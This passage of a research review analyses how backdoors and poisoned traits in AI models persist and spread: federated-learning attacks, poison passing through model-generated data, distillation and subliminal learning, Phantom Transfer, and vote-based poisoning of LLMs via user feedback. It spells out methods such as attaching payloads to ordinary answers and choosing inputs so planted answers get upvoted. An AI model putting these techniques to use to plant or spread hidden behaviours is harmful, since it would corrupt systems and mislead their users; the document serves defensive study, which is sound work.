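Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. At first, the poisoned model sometimes switched language after phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. A few clean rounds could therefore make a backdoor harder to discover by accident.

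Backdoors planted by fine-tuning were easier to remove. In Llama-3.1, training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the ASR to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Training directly against the planted behaviour was even faster. For GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 German questions with English answers brought the ASR below 30%.

### Attackers who keep coming back

Researchers have studied repeated attacks longest in federated learning, where many devices or organisations train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some participants. They train it on their own data and send back the changes, which the server averages to make the next version. Training can run for thousands of rounds, and a malicious participant may join many of them.

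Such an attacker often has more power than someone who can only poison data, because a participant can send back any changes, including greatly enlarged ones. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), one manipulated update immediately raised a backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, and the rate then gradually declined. An attacker who only poisoned the data and took part in a single round failed to plant the backdoor.

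In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an attacker stays longer and then leaves. They trained a small network to predict the next word in Reddit comments. Ten of 8,000 devices took part in each round, and during the attack one of the ten belonged to the attacker. The table gives the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds it stayed above 50% accuracy after the attacker left, with a column for each of three sets of triggers.

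| Rounds with the attacker | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 17 | 18 |
| 60 | 18 | 25 | 63 |
| 80 | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 100 | 55 | 108 | 159 |

This attack reached 100% accuracy on every set within 40 rounds. The next 60 rounds couldn't raise that figure, but they made the backdoor last five to nine times as long. A test during the attack would not have shown this effect of the extra doses.

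The results also suggest that retention per round was much higher than 0.8. At 0.8, a backdoor gets within about 1% of its ceiling after 20 rounds, so the difference between 40 and 100 rounds would be negligible. A federated round is usually a much smaller update than a new release of a commercial model, which could explain why the backdoor faded more slowly. The last 20 rounds added less to the lifespan than the 20 before them in all three columns. That may be a sign of a ceiling, though four points per column are too few to establish one.

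The backdoor faded sooner when there were gaps between doses. It lasted 11 rounds when the attacker joined every second round of an 80-round attack, compared with 17 when the attacker joined 40 rounds in a row. The attacker took part in 40 rounds in both cases, so the difference is probably because clean updates partly erased the backdoor between doses.

### Is it the number of doses or the design?

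Many later papers credit long-lasting backdoors to the attack's design, such as splitting the trigger into pieces and giving one to each attacker. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, argue that much of the added durability came from using more attackers, who together submit more poisoned updates.

In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier and added four manipulated updates, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. The attack success rate was 90–98% after the last of these, and almost as high with a single manipulated update. After 100 clean rounds, however, the rate was 22.8 points higher for the backdoor from four attackers than for the one from a single update. It mattered fairly little whether the four updates came from four participants or from one who returned, as the rate for one attacker who submitted four updates was within 6.1 points of the rate for four attackers.

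Their main experiment is closer to ordinary data poisoning, because the attackers trained on poisoned data and didn't enlarge their updates. The server picked 10 of 100 participants at random in each of 200 rounds, so one attacker would take part about 20 times, and four attackers about 80 times in total. With four attackers instead of one, the attack success rate on colour photographs was about 36 points higher, both at the end of the attack and after 100 clean rounds.

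The same comparison casts doubt on some claims about trigger design. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that giving 14 attackers overlapping combinations of trigger pieces raised the ASR on traffic signs by over 50% compared with an earlier attack, measured 120 rounds after the poisoning. But when Lian and colleagues compared combinations like these with 14 attackers who each used the complete trigger, the combinations added at most about nine points. Increasing the number of attackers from one to 14 had added 49 to 83 points.

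The attack's design still matters in other cases. In the Reddit experiment, Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack that changes only weights honest participants rarely change. After 40 rounds of poisoning, its backdoor lasted 54 to 70 rounds, three to six times as long as the ordinary attack's. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), attackers took part for 400 rounds and then left, and the backdoor remained strong for over 1,000 more. That attack optimises its trigger, so the comparison with an unpoisoned model discussed earlier would matter here too.

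Lian and colleagues also distinguish exposure, which is the attack's success while poisoning continues, from persistence, which is its success after poisoning stops. Of the 19 studies they reviewed, 12 reported no period of purely clean training, so a high ASR in those studies might reflect accumulated doses or only the most recent one. Their own evidence is also limited because it covers only image classifiers, uses five runs per comparison, and includes an experiment with four updates that they added after seeing the main results.

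### Occasional doses look more normal

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compared occasional with continuous poisoning in a system that detects crimes and accidents in surveillance video. Four organisations trained the system together over 1,000 rounds, and one of them maliciously taught it to treat such events as normal when the scene was dark.

With ordinary averaging, continuous poisoning reduced the detector's accuracy on clean video by 7.5 points on average, a drop an operator might well notice. Occasional poisoning reduced it by only 1.7 points, less than its normal variation from round to round, but produced a weaker backdoor, with a peak success rate of 57% instead of 77%.

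The experiment doesn't show that smaller or rarer doses last longer, although the paper presents occasional poisoning as especially durable. With ordinary averaging, the backdoor took 120 rounds to settle below a 25% success rate after occasional poisoning and 82 after continuous poisoning. With FedProx, a method that discourages participants from moving far from the shared model, it took 119 rounds after occasional poisoning and 136 after continuous poisoning. The 25% threshold is also quite low, since even an unpoisoned detector can miss events in the dark. The experiment does support the idea that smaller or rarer doses are less conspicuous.

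Federated learning resembles repeated retraining more closely than Sanderson and colleagues' pipeline does, because it repeats the same kind of training. But the models are small, the rounds are short, and many of the attackers could manipulate the model updates directly. The language-model experiments use only poisoned data, as an outsider would have to, but stop after two or three doses. None of these studies tested a small dose of poisoned data in each of ten successive retraining rounds of a large language model, so we don't know how much of the effect would last from one round to the next or how strong it could become.

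## Does poison pass through the training data a model generates?

Developers routinely use one model to prepare training data for the next, so a poisoned model could poison that data without further action by the attacker.

An older model can write training examples for its successor, usually by answering a large collection of questions, or it can label text from elsewhere, for example by scoring it. Cursor did something similar when it had Grok 4.5 rewrite fine-tuning examples for Grok 4.6. If the older model has a backdoor, some of the examples it prepares may contain poison. A successor that learns the backdoor from them could poison the data for a third model.

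### The reproduction factor

Whether the poison spreads or dies out depends on its reproduction factor, R:

R = poisoned examples in the next dataset / poisoned examples in this dataset

R is the average number of poisoned examples that each poisoned example leads to in the next round of training data. Epidemiologists use a similar number for how many people each infected person infects. With an R of 0.5, 1,000 poisoned examples lead to 500, then 250, and the poison eventually dies out. The number of poisoned examples grows only if R is above 1, and it stops growing once they fill the dataset.

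If the developer trains each new model from a clean base on only generated data, R replaces the bracketed term in the formula for a backdoor's strength. If the developer instead updates the previous checkpoint, the backdoor can also survive in the weights, even when R is zero.

For a model that answers questions, and datasets of equal size, R works out as:

R = g × q × a / p

Here p is the poisoned share of the current dataset, and g is the share of the next dataset that the model generates. Of the questions the model answers, q is the share that involve the poisoned topic or contain the trigger, and a is the fraction of those that get a poisoned answer. The attacker has some control over p and a, but the developer usually decides g and q.

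### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, measured how much poison reaches synthetic data. They poisoned 2% of the data used to fine-tune a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights. Some of the poison taught the model a false fact or a bias, and some planted standard backdoors. The researchers then asked the poisoned models clean questions from the same sources and counted the answers that contained the poisoned content.

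Hardly any poison passed into the generated data. One standard backdoor made its model refuse every triggered request in the test, but the poisoned content appeared in only 0.02% of the answers to clean questions, which gives an R of 0.01. The paper reports that the poisoned share of synthetic data is generally below 0.1%. Several of its results are higher, but the highest, 1.1% for a false fact, gives an R of only 0.55.

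The main reason is that ordinary questions are rarely about the poisoned topic. Liang and colleagues checked more than four million questions from public datasets. The share relevant to the poison was 0.09%, 0.23%, 0.24% or practically zero, depending on the topic and the dataset.

Suppose a developer's dataset has a million examples, 1% of them poisoned, and the model writes the entire next dataset by answering a million new questions. If 0.09% of those questions are relevant, the model can give at most 900 poisoned answers. The first dataset had 10,000 poisoned examples, so R is at most 0.09. More poison doesn't help the attacker, because even if 40% of the first dataset were poisoned, the next would still contain at most 900 poisoned answers, and R would fall to at most about 0.002.

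But this calculation covers only one generation, and the next could be different. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a few dozen to a few hundred poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor. If 900 are also enough here, the second model would give poisoned answers to the relevant questions too, generating roughly 900 poisoned examples for the next model. R would then be about 1, and the poison would persist at a low level.

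Liang and colleagues ran a test over five generations, and the attack success rate of ordinary poison dropped sharply after the first. But their fine-tuning datasets had only 4,000 to 5,000 examples, and 0.09% of 5,000 is four or five. The test therefore doesn't show whether ordinary poison could persist in a much larger dataset.

A backdoor triggered by a rare string is even less likely to spread this way, because ordinary questions never contain the string. The attacker could get around this if the developer reuses real users' questions, since anyone with an account can type the trigger into one. Liang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had no influence over the questions.

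The risk is also greater when a model generates the inputs as well as the answers. *Data-Chain Backdoor*, a 2025 study of diffusion models (a common type of image generator), found that poisoned generators reproduced the trigger in their synthetic images. It also found that models trained on those images learned backdoors about as effective as those from conventional poisoning. This suggests that deep generative replay, the method described earlier in which a second model imitates old data, could also preserve a trigger.

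### Attaching poison to ordinary answers

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack to overcome the shortage of relevant questions. The attacker inserts the content to be spread, called the payload, into normal answers on unrelated subjects, rather than adding separate examples about the poisoned topic. The model learns to insert the payload into its answers to all kinds of questions. For a backdoor, the payload is text that states the trigger and the response to it.

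The table shows the results for the refusal backdoor mentioned above, with 2% of the data poisoned each time.

| How the attacker added the poison | ASR in the poisoned model | Generated answers with the payload | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| As separate examples | 100% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| Attached to ordinary answers | 58% | 57% | 28 |
| Half of each | 100% | 79% | 39 |

In most versions of the attack, the payload appeared in roughly 20–85% of the generated answers, but in a few it barely spread. R can stay this high for only one generation, because once the payload is in 80% of the data, R cannot exceed 1.25.

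The size of the jump is puzzling because a model that faithfully imitated its training data would insert the payload into about 2% of its answers. The paper's explanation is careful placement of the payload, but random placement also raised the share to 40–67% in the experiments on facts and biases. Careful placement therefore can't fully explain the jump, and a replication by another group would be valuable.

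The paper reports that models trained on the infected data had an attack success rate (ASR) comparable to that of the original poisoned model. In the five-generation test, the ASR of the attached poison held steady or rose. But the "half of each" version may be less effective after the first generation, because the next model receives the poison only in its attached form. The paper notes that this version doesn't guarantee a high ASR in later models.

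The attack is also easy to notice. In one poisoned example, an itinerary for a virtual tour of Africa contains an insult to an American politician. A developer who read a handful of answers from an infected dataset would probably notice, but smoother wording made the payload harder for an automatic detector to find.

### When the older model supplies probabilities

A model's written answers give the next model fairly little information about a hidden backdoor. In distillation, the new model (the student) can instead learn from the probabilities that the older model (the teacher) gives to each possible word, including words the teacher didn't write.

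*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. The teachers refused 99–100% of requests that contained the trigger. The students then trained on ordinary instructions, with no examples of the backdoor. The table shows the share of triggered requests that each student refused after this training.

| Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
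|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion weights | 0% | 19% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion weights | 3% | 69% |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | 0% | 56.5% |
| Gemma, 4 billion weights | 1.5% | 85.5% |

These results are for the most successful of four triggers, which consisted of common words. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) introduced this kind of trigger after finding that existing backdoors didn't reliably survive distillation. A rare trigger almost never appears in the distillation data, but common words do, and the teacher's probabilities shift slightly whenever some of them appear.

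By contrast, knowledge of a benchmark passed from teacher to student even through text. A teacher trained on questions from a science test raised a Gemma student's score on that test from 29% to 36%, although the student saw only the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that such knowledge affects all of the teacher's output, whereas a backdoor affects it only when the trigger appears.

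Text can still pass on a backdoor if the training questions contain the trigger. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) used comparison students to separate the teacher's influence from that of the triggered data. With Llama and Gemma, the comparison students learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled ones, so the teacher contributed little. With a smaller Qwen student, the teacher was essential, and its influence came mostly through the text it generated.

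Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, found that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student even in on-policy distillation, a newer method in which the student writes all the answers and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next word. This method seems safer because a clean student starts by writing normal answers, so it never sees an example of the planted response. The study used models that answer questions about images, and a teacher that refused whenever an image contained a faint texture.

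The result depended on a sharp threshold in the share of the student's training images that contained the trigger. With one pair of models, the backdoor's attack success rate was 0% at shares up to 5%, 4% at 7.5%, and 99% at 10%. Across six pairs, the first sign of a backdoor appeared at shares between 2.5% and 12.5%.

A short calculation, which doesn't come from the paper, helps explain the threshold. Let u be the student's probability of writing the first word of a refusal, let v be the teacher's, and let D be the overall mismatch between their probabilities for the next word. Each training step pushes the student towards that word with a strength proportional to:

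u × (log(v/u) + D)

When u is tiny, the push is tiny too, however strongly the teacher favours a refusal. The backdoor therefore starts slowly and then rises suddenly, as in the RL experiments described earlier. Once the student starts to write refusals, the teacher's probabilities also support the rest of the refusal.

In this experiment, the attacker needed images containing the trigger in the student's data. Fu and colleagues also designed a version in which the attacker controls only the teacher and the student trains on clean public data. In both versions, they tested only one transfer from teacher to student, so the growth they observed took place within one training run, not over several generations.

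### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes an accidental case that shows how an unwanted behaviour can reach a successor model in a real product.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and OpenAI wasn't alarmed at first. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which means the mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

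OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words. During training, the words also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as with them.

The company describes a loop in which RL makes the words more common in the model's answers, and fine-tuning on those answers makes the words more common still. It found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

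In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress the words.

This has a lot in common with an attack. The Nerdy setting worked like a leaky trigger, the behaviour passed to a successor through generated data, and removing the original setting didn't remove the behaviour. The delay is especially relevant to data poisoning because the developer was already training the next model when it found the problem.

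There was no attacker, though, and nobody tried to hide anything. Users could see the goblins and staff could search for the word, but an attacker would choose something harder to spot.

We also can't calculate R from this episode, because OpenAI's figures don't separate the two possible causes. GPT-5.5 may have learned the habit from the reused answers, from the faulty reward if it was still active early in that model's training, or from both.

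### Traits hidden in unrelated data

OpenAI could search for goblins because the unwanted behaviour was visible in the data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that such behaviour isn't always visible in the data that transmits it. The researchers had a teacher model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, filtered out everything except the numbers, and trained a student model on what was left. The student then developed a preference for owls. Broader misbehaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026.

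The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, or from very similar ones. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this, and a simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the model's output on number sequences. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's numbers changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is:

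d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

Because a square can't be negative, training on the teacher's numbers never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. The student can also pick up some of the teacher's other behaviors this way. The argument fails if the two models start from different base models, because the same change in weights would then have a different effect.

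In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect also depended on how many weights were trained. They studied open models trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains a small set of added weights. In one test, a Qwen model originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, it mentioned them in 50% of answers with a medium-sized set of added weights but only 10% with the largest. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

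It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. For the student that reached 50%, removing the system prompt cut the figure to about 13%.

These results suggest that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on poison, but they may not apply to the GPT-4.1 models in the original experiments, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A developer who repeatedly fine-tunes the same base model with LoRA would also meet both main conditions.

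*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) extended the effect to labelling. In the experiments, a judge model scored a student's outputs during RL, and the student acquired the judge's traits through the scores alone.

### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed an attack that doesn't need a shared base model. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain person, country or religion while giving short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining data looked like harmless examples of short answers.

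The attack passed from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, among other combinations. When asked for its favourites, the GPT-4.1 student chose Ronald Reagan 80% of the time after training on the pro-Reagan data, and the United Kingdom 50% of the time after training on the pro-UK data. Students trained on clean data almost never gave either answer. The strength of the effect varied a lot between models. After training on the pro-Reagan data, one Qwen student chose Reagan in 96% of its answers, but a newer Gemma student did so in only 6%.

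For most targets, the attack survived all 11 data defences in the paper. After another model paraphrased every answer, GPT-4.1 still chose Reagan 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that models from different families learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, so the signal may lie in style and framing rather than particular words.

They also made a backdoor version, in which mentioning Reagan in the question made the students more favourable to Catholicism. Half of the training data for this version was poisoned, compared with all of it in the main experiments. The strength of the attack depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not on their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Mixing in clean data should therefore weaken this attack, in contrast to the backdoors that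 Souly and colleagues studied.

R is hard to measure here because no single example is recognisably poisoned. Comparing the strength of the trait in successive models is more practical. Draganov and colleagues tested only one generation, with a teacher following explicit instructions. It is still an open question whether one of their students could pass the preference to a student of its own.

### Three or more generations

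At least four published experiments have followed a trait through three or more generations of training on model outputs. Only the five-generation test by Liang and colleagues involved deliberate poisoning. The others studied preferences, personalities or political bias, which, unlike backdoors, usually appear without a trigger.

In the longest test of subliminal learning, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues taught three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and followed each line for ten generations. Every new student started as a fresh copy of the original model and trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor, so the preference could pass on only through those numbers. The researchers counted mentions of owls and measured how far each student's internal activity had moved in the direction typical of an owl-loving teacher.

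| Generation | Answers that mention owls | Internal trace, relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 1.00 |
| First student | 55.6% | 0.71–0.80 |
| Tenth student | 21.1% | 0.56–0.58 |

Nearly half of the effect disappeared in the first step. After that, each generation kept on average about 90% of the previous one's rate, and the losses became smaller. The preference never grew, but it was still present after ten generations.

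The preference could also be present without showing in the students' answers. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, yet the internal trace remained. A developer who tested only the answers could easily have concluded that the preference was gone. The researchers then took the difference between a tenth student's internal activity and the original model's, and added it to the original model's activity. With no system prompt, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers at the highest setting.

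The three lines aren't a typical sample, because the researchers chose two of them for having teachers that produced plenty of usable numbers. All eight teachers they trained mentioned owls every time, but the share of outputs that passed the filter for number sequences ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across teachers. In a fourth line, the teacher answered mostly in words, so few examples passed the filter, and the preference disappeared.

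The broadest study, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), tested seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, and left the trait visible in the data. When each new model started from the original one, traits mostly faded or held steady, in some runs for 20 cycles.

The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth cycle or later. This happened in 12 of 270 runs that used free-form documents. Small changes could reverse the result. In a similar experiment with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and faded when it trained on 26. Amplification also tended to ruin the model's writing, and one model eventually produced almost nothing but emojis.

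This is roughly what you would expect from imitation. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would show the trait exactly as often, which corresponds to an R of 1. Growth needs something that favours the trait over other outputs, such as the reward behind the goblins. (Roe and colleagues do cite an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, from 2025, in which political bias grew over repeated training of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.)

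Preference training can provide such an advantage. Roe and colleagues also ran cycles of direct preference optimisation (DPO). In every pair of answers, they labelled the latest model's answer "better" and the original model's answer "worse". Training strengthened whatever distinguished the two, which was mainly the trait.

When each cycle continued from the previous checkpoint, the trait reliably grew, and in some runs it reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared, with one exception where it stopped after the second cycle. For developers who use continual learning, the growth across successive checkpoints is the most worrying of the multi-generation results.

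However, the researchers built in the preference by making the latest model's answer always win. Real users might like a little more flattery or optimism at first and then turn against it, and whether the trait kept growing would depend on their choices.

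## What happens when users' choices decide what the model learns next?

Some products show users several outputs and let them choose. An image generator might offer four pictures, and the user enlarges the one they like best. If the developer trains the next model on the pictures that users picked, similar pictures become more common in what later users see. Thumbs-up ratings can have the same effect, because the developer can train on the answers that users liked and drop the rest.

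An attacker needs only user accounts to join this loop. Whether a few malicious users can change the model in ways other users don't want depends mostly on what those other users think of the result.

### The update rule

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) modelled this loop with some malicious users in it. Their example is a company that hires people to vote on a rival's platform so that the rival's model drifts away from what its customers like.

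In each round, the current model produces K random outputs and a user picks one. Each output x has a weight h(x) for honest users. If one output has twice the weight of another, an honest user who sees both is twice as likely to pick it. Malicious users choose the same way but use their own weights, m(x). In the paper, the weights are exponentials of a reward, so h(x) is e to the power r(x). The developer then trains the next model to reproduce the picked outputs.

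When K is very large, the rule is:

p(t+1, x) = p(t, x) × [(1 − φ) × h(x)/H + φ × m(x)/M]

Here p(t, x) is the share of the model's outputs in round t that are x, and φ is the fraction of users who are malicious. H and M are the average honest and malicious weights over the model's current outputs. If honest users like an output more than average, its h(x)/H is above 1.

The bracketed term multiplies the output's share, so the output becomes more common when the term is above 1 and rarer when it is below 1. The rule assumes that training is perfect, so that the new model exactly copies the mix of picked outputs.

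### An example with two outputs

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Suppose a model can give only an ordinary output or a planted one, and initially gives the planted one 1% of the time. Two percent of users are malicious and favour the planted output 50 to 1. Honest users have no preference, so they give each output a weight of 1.

The average malicious weight is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.49. The bracket for the planted output is therefore:

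0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50/1.49 = 0.98 + 0.67 = 1.65

The share rises to 1.65% after one round, 2.5% after two and 3.6% after three. It reaches about 14% after ten rounds and passes 50% after 40. It keeps rising towards 100% because nothing lowers it.

The planted output's growth slows because malicious users make only 2% of the picks. At first they pick it about a third of the time. Once it is common, they pick it nearly every time, so they can't add any more.

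If honest users mildly dislike the planted output and give it a weight of 0.5, the first bracket is 1.16. The output's share still rises, but it reaches only 1.9% after ten rounds and settles at exactly 2%, where the honest part of the bracket (0.495) and the malicious part (0.505) add up to 1. If the planted output started at 50%, it would fall to 35% in the next round and keep falling towards 2%.

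The planted output's growth is limited because honest users' dislike removes a fraction of its share in every round, while malicious users can add only a fixed amount. This is the accumulating case from earlier in the report, with the honest weight acting as retention and the malicious picks as the fresh dose. Even if malicious users picked the planted output every time, they could not hold its share above 0.02/(1 − 0.5), or 4%.

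Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, proved a similar limit for two groups of honest users with conflicting tastes. If a fraction q of the choices follow the minority's taste, the minority's favourite outputs end up with a share of at most q/(1 − κ), where κ measures how much the majority's taste still supports those outputs. With q = 0.02 and κ = 0.5, the limit is also 4%.

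In the image experiments, minorities did even worse than this theory suggests. When 30% of the choices followed one taste and 70% followed another, almost all the images ended up in a single class. This is mildly reassuring about small groups of attackers, though the experiment didn't include any attackers.

For the two-output example, the planted output's final share is:

φ/(1 − h) − (1 − φ)/(m − 1)

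Here h and m are the planted output's honest and malicious weights, and the ordinary output has a weight of 1. If the result is above 1, the planted output takes over completely, and if it is below 0, the output dies out. With 2% malicious users and m = 50, the final share depends heavily on h:

| Honest weight of the planted output | Final share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.75 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 18% |
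| 0.95 | 38% |
| 1 | 100% |

An attacker can take over completely only if the honest weight is above about 0.98. The attacker therefore does best with something that honest users barely notice, such as a subtle slant or an insecure line of code that runs without errors.

The weight honest users give the planted output also determines what happens to it if the malicious users leave. If honest users are indifferent, the planted output keeps its current share. If they give it a weight of 0.5, its share roughly halves each round. If they slightly prefer it, with a weight of 1.1, its share grows by about 10% per round while it is rare. Only this last case is compounding in the sense used in this report.

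### The covariance condition

Wei and Zhang mainly wanted to know whether honest users get more of what they like over time. With many options per choice, the average honest weight H changes in one round by:

(1 − φ) × Var(h)/H + φ × Cov(h, m)/M

Var(h) is the variance of the honest weights across the model's outputs. It can't be negative, so honest choices never make things worse for honest users. Cov(h, m) is the covariance between the honest and malicious weights. It is positive if malicious users tend to favour the same outputs as honest users, and negative if they tend to favour outputs honest users dislike. For smaller numbers of options, Wei and Zhang prove upper and lower bounds that use the same two quantities.

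If the covariance is zero or positive, H rises or stays the same, and the paper calls the loop robust. If the covariance is negative, H can fall, but the model may still improve if the variance term outweighs the covariance term. In the example above, when honest users dislike the planted output, the two terms cancel exactly at a share of 2%.

However, this condition doesn't protect against a behaviour that honest users don't notice. If they are indifferent, h is the same for every output, so the variance and the covariance are both zero. The planted output still takes over, but this measure doesn't show it. A developer who tracks average user satisfaction would miss it too.

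### Why real data isn't enough

A common remedy for models that train on their own output is to mix in real data, meaning data that no model generated. Wei and Zhang include this by making a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of each round's training data real. In the long run, they can guarantee only that H stays above:

H(real) + φ × (1 + λ) × Cov(min)

H(real) is the average honest weight across the real data, and Cov(min) is the lowest covariance in any round. If that covariance is negative, the guaranteed level is below what the real data alone would give. This doesn't prove the model will fall that far. But real data pulls the model towards the mix it contains, which may not be what users prefer.

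Real data helps in the two-output example. Suppose honest users are indifferent between the two outputs and the planted output makes up 1% of the real data. If a tenth of each round's training data is real, the planted output settles at about 14% instead of taking over. If half is real, it settles at about 2%, which is still twice its share of the real data.

In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) studied users whose tastes are noisy and differ from person to person. They found that without real data, small changes in users' preferences can greatly change the model that retraining eventually produces. They proved that the retraining loop is stable if the share of real data is above 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of outputs a user chooses from. This guarantee requires more than half the data to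 be real when users choose between two outputs, and more than three quarters when they choose among four. Stability means that a small disturbance has a limited effect, so an attacker can still shift the result somewhat.

### Flipping a fifth of the comparisons

Wei and Zhang tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated users liked airplanes best, then cars, and so on down to trucks. In each round, an image generator made 50,000 pictures. A reward model, trained on comparisons between pairs of pictures, chose 25,000 of them for the next round of training.

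With honest comparisons, the generator produced more and more airplanes. The researchers then reversed 20% of the comparisons. When they chose these at random, the outcome varied a lot between runs. Users' average reward kept rising late in one run and gradually fell in another.

Reversing a carefully chosen 20% of the comparisons did much more damage, and the generator ended up making mostly pictures of horses, ships and other things users liked least. The attacker chose the comparisons by learning users' tastes from its own customers, then searching for reversals that would make the covariance as negative as possible without making the resulting reward model look too unusual.

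Adding real photographs brought the mix of classes closer to that of the real collection but didn't restore the users' preference for airplanes.

Twenty percent is a large share of comparisons for an attacker to control, and the experiment involved no real people. The attacker also aimed to make the whole model worse, and a developer would probably notice users becoming less satisfied. The experiment is therefore better evidence that corrupted choices can steer a model over many rounds than that a small group could use them to plant a hidden behaviour.

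### If users' tastes change too

In the two-output example, honest users never change their minds. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let tastes drift towards whatever the model shows:

new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × average features of the new model's outputs

If that happened in the example, honest users might get used to the planted output. As its honest weight rose from 0.5 towards 1, the cap would rise from 2% towards 100%.

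The researchers ran the loop for 20 rounds with an image generator. When users started out preferring airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate instead. In both cases, the classes stayed close to equal when 90% of the training data was real. They were less equal when half of it was real, and in one such test four of the less popular classes ended at about 6–8% each instead of 10%.

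These results are weak evidence about drift itself. The researchers set β to 0.01, so more than 80% of the users' original taste remained after 20 rounds, and fixed tastes would probably have produced nearly the same takeover. Their theorem that an early lead locks in applies only to an output that already makes up at least three quarters of what the model produces, so it doesn't show that an attacker could start from 1% and rely on changing tastes to take over.

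*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends the theory to several models that train on one another's user-picked outputs. In such a system, votes on one platform could also affect a model on another.

### Planting facts with votes

In the models above, users choose among the outputs they are given. A chatbot user can also influence what those outputs are by writing the prompt. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could use that influence to teach a language model something false.

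The attacker writes prompts that make the model about equally likely to give a normal answer or the planted one, and then upvotes the planted answer when it appears. The uncertainty is useful because upvoting an answer the model was certain to give would teach it very little. In a check of this step, GPT-5 gave the planted answer in 43% of attempts.

The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, and a training method that uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The training set had 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. After training, the researchers tested the model without the attacker's prompts, using multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option.

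For a made-up animal, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51–65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had written the prompts. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model had only two options, so in the weakest case, at 51%, the votes left it choosing the false claim about as often as random guessing would. Its general knowledge scores hardly changed.

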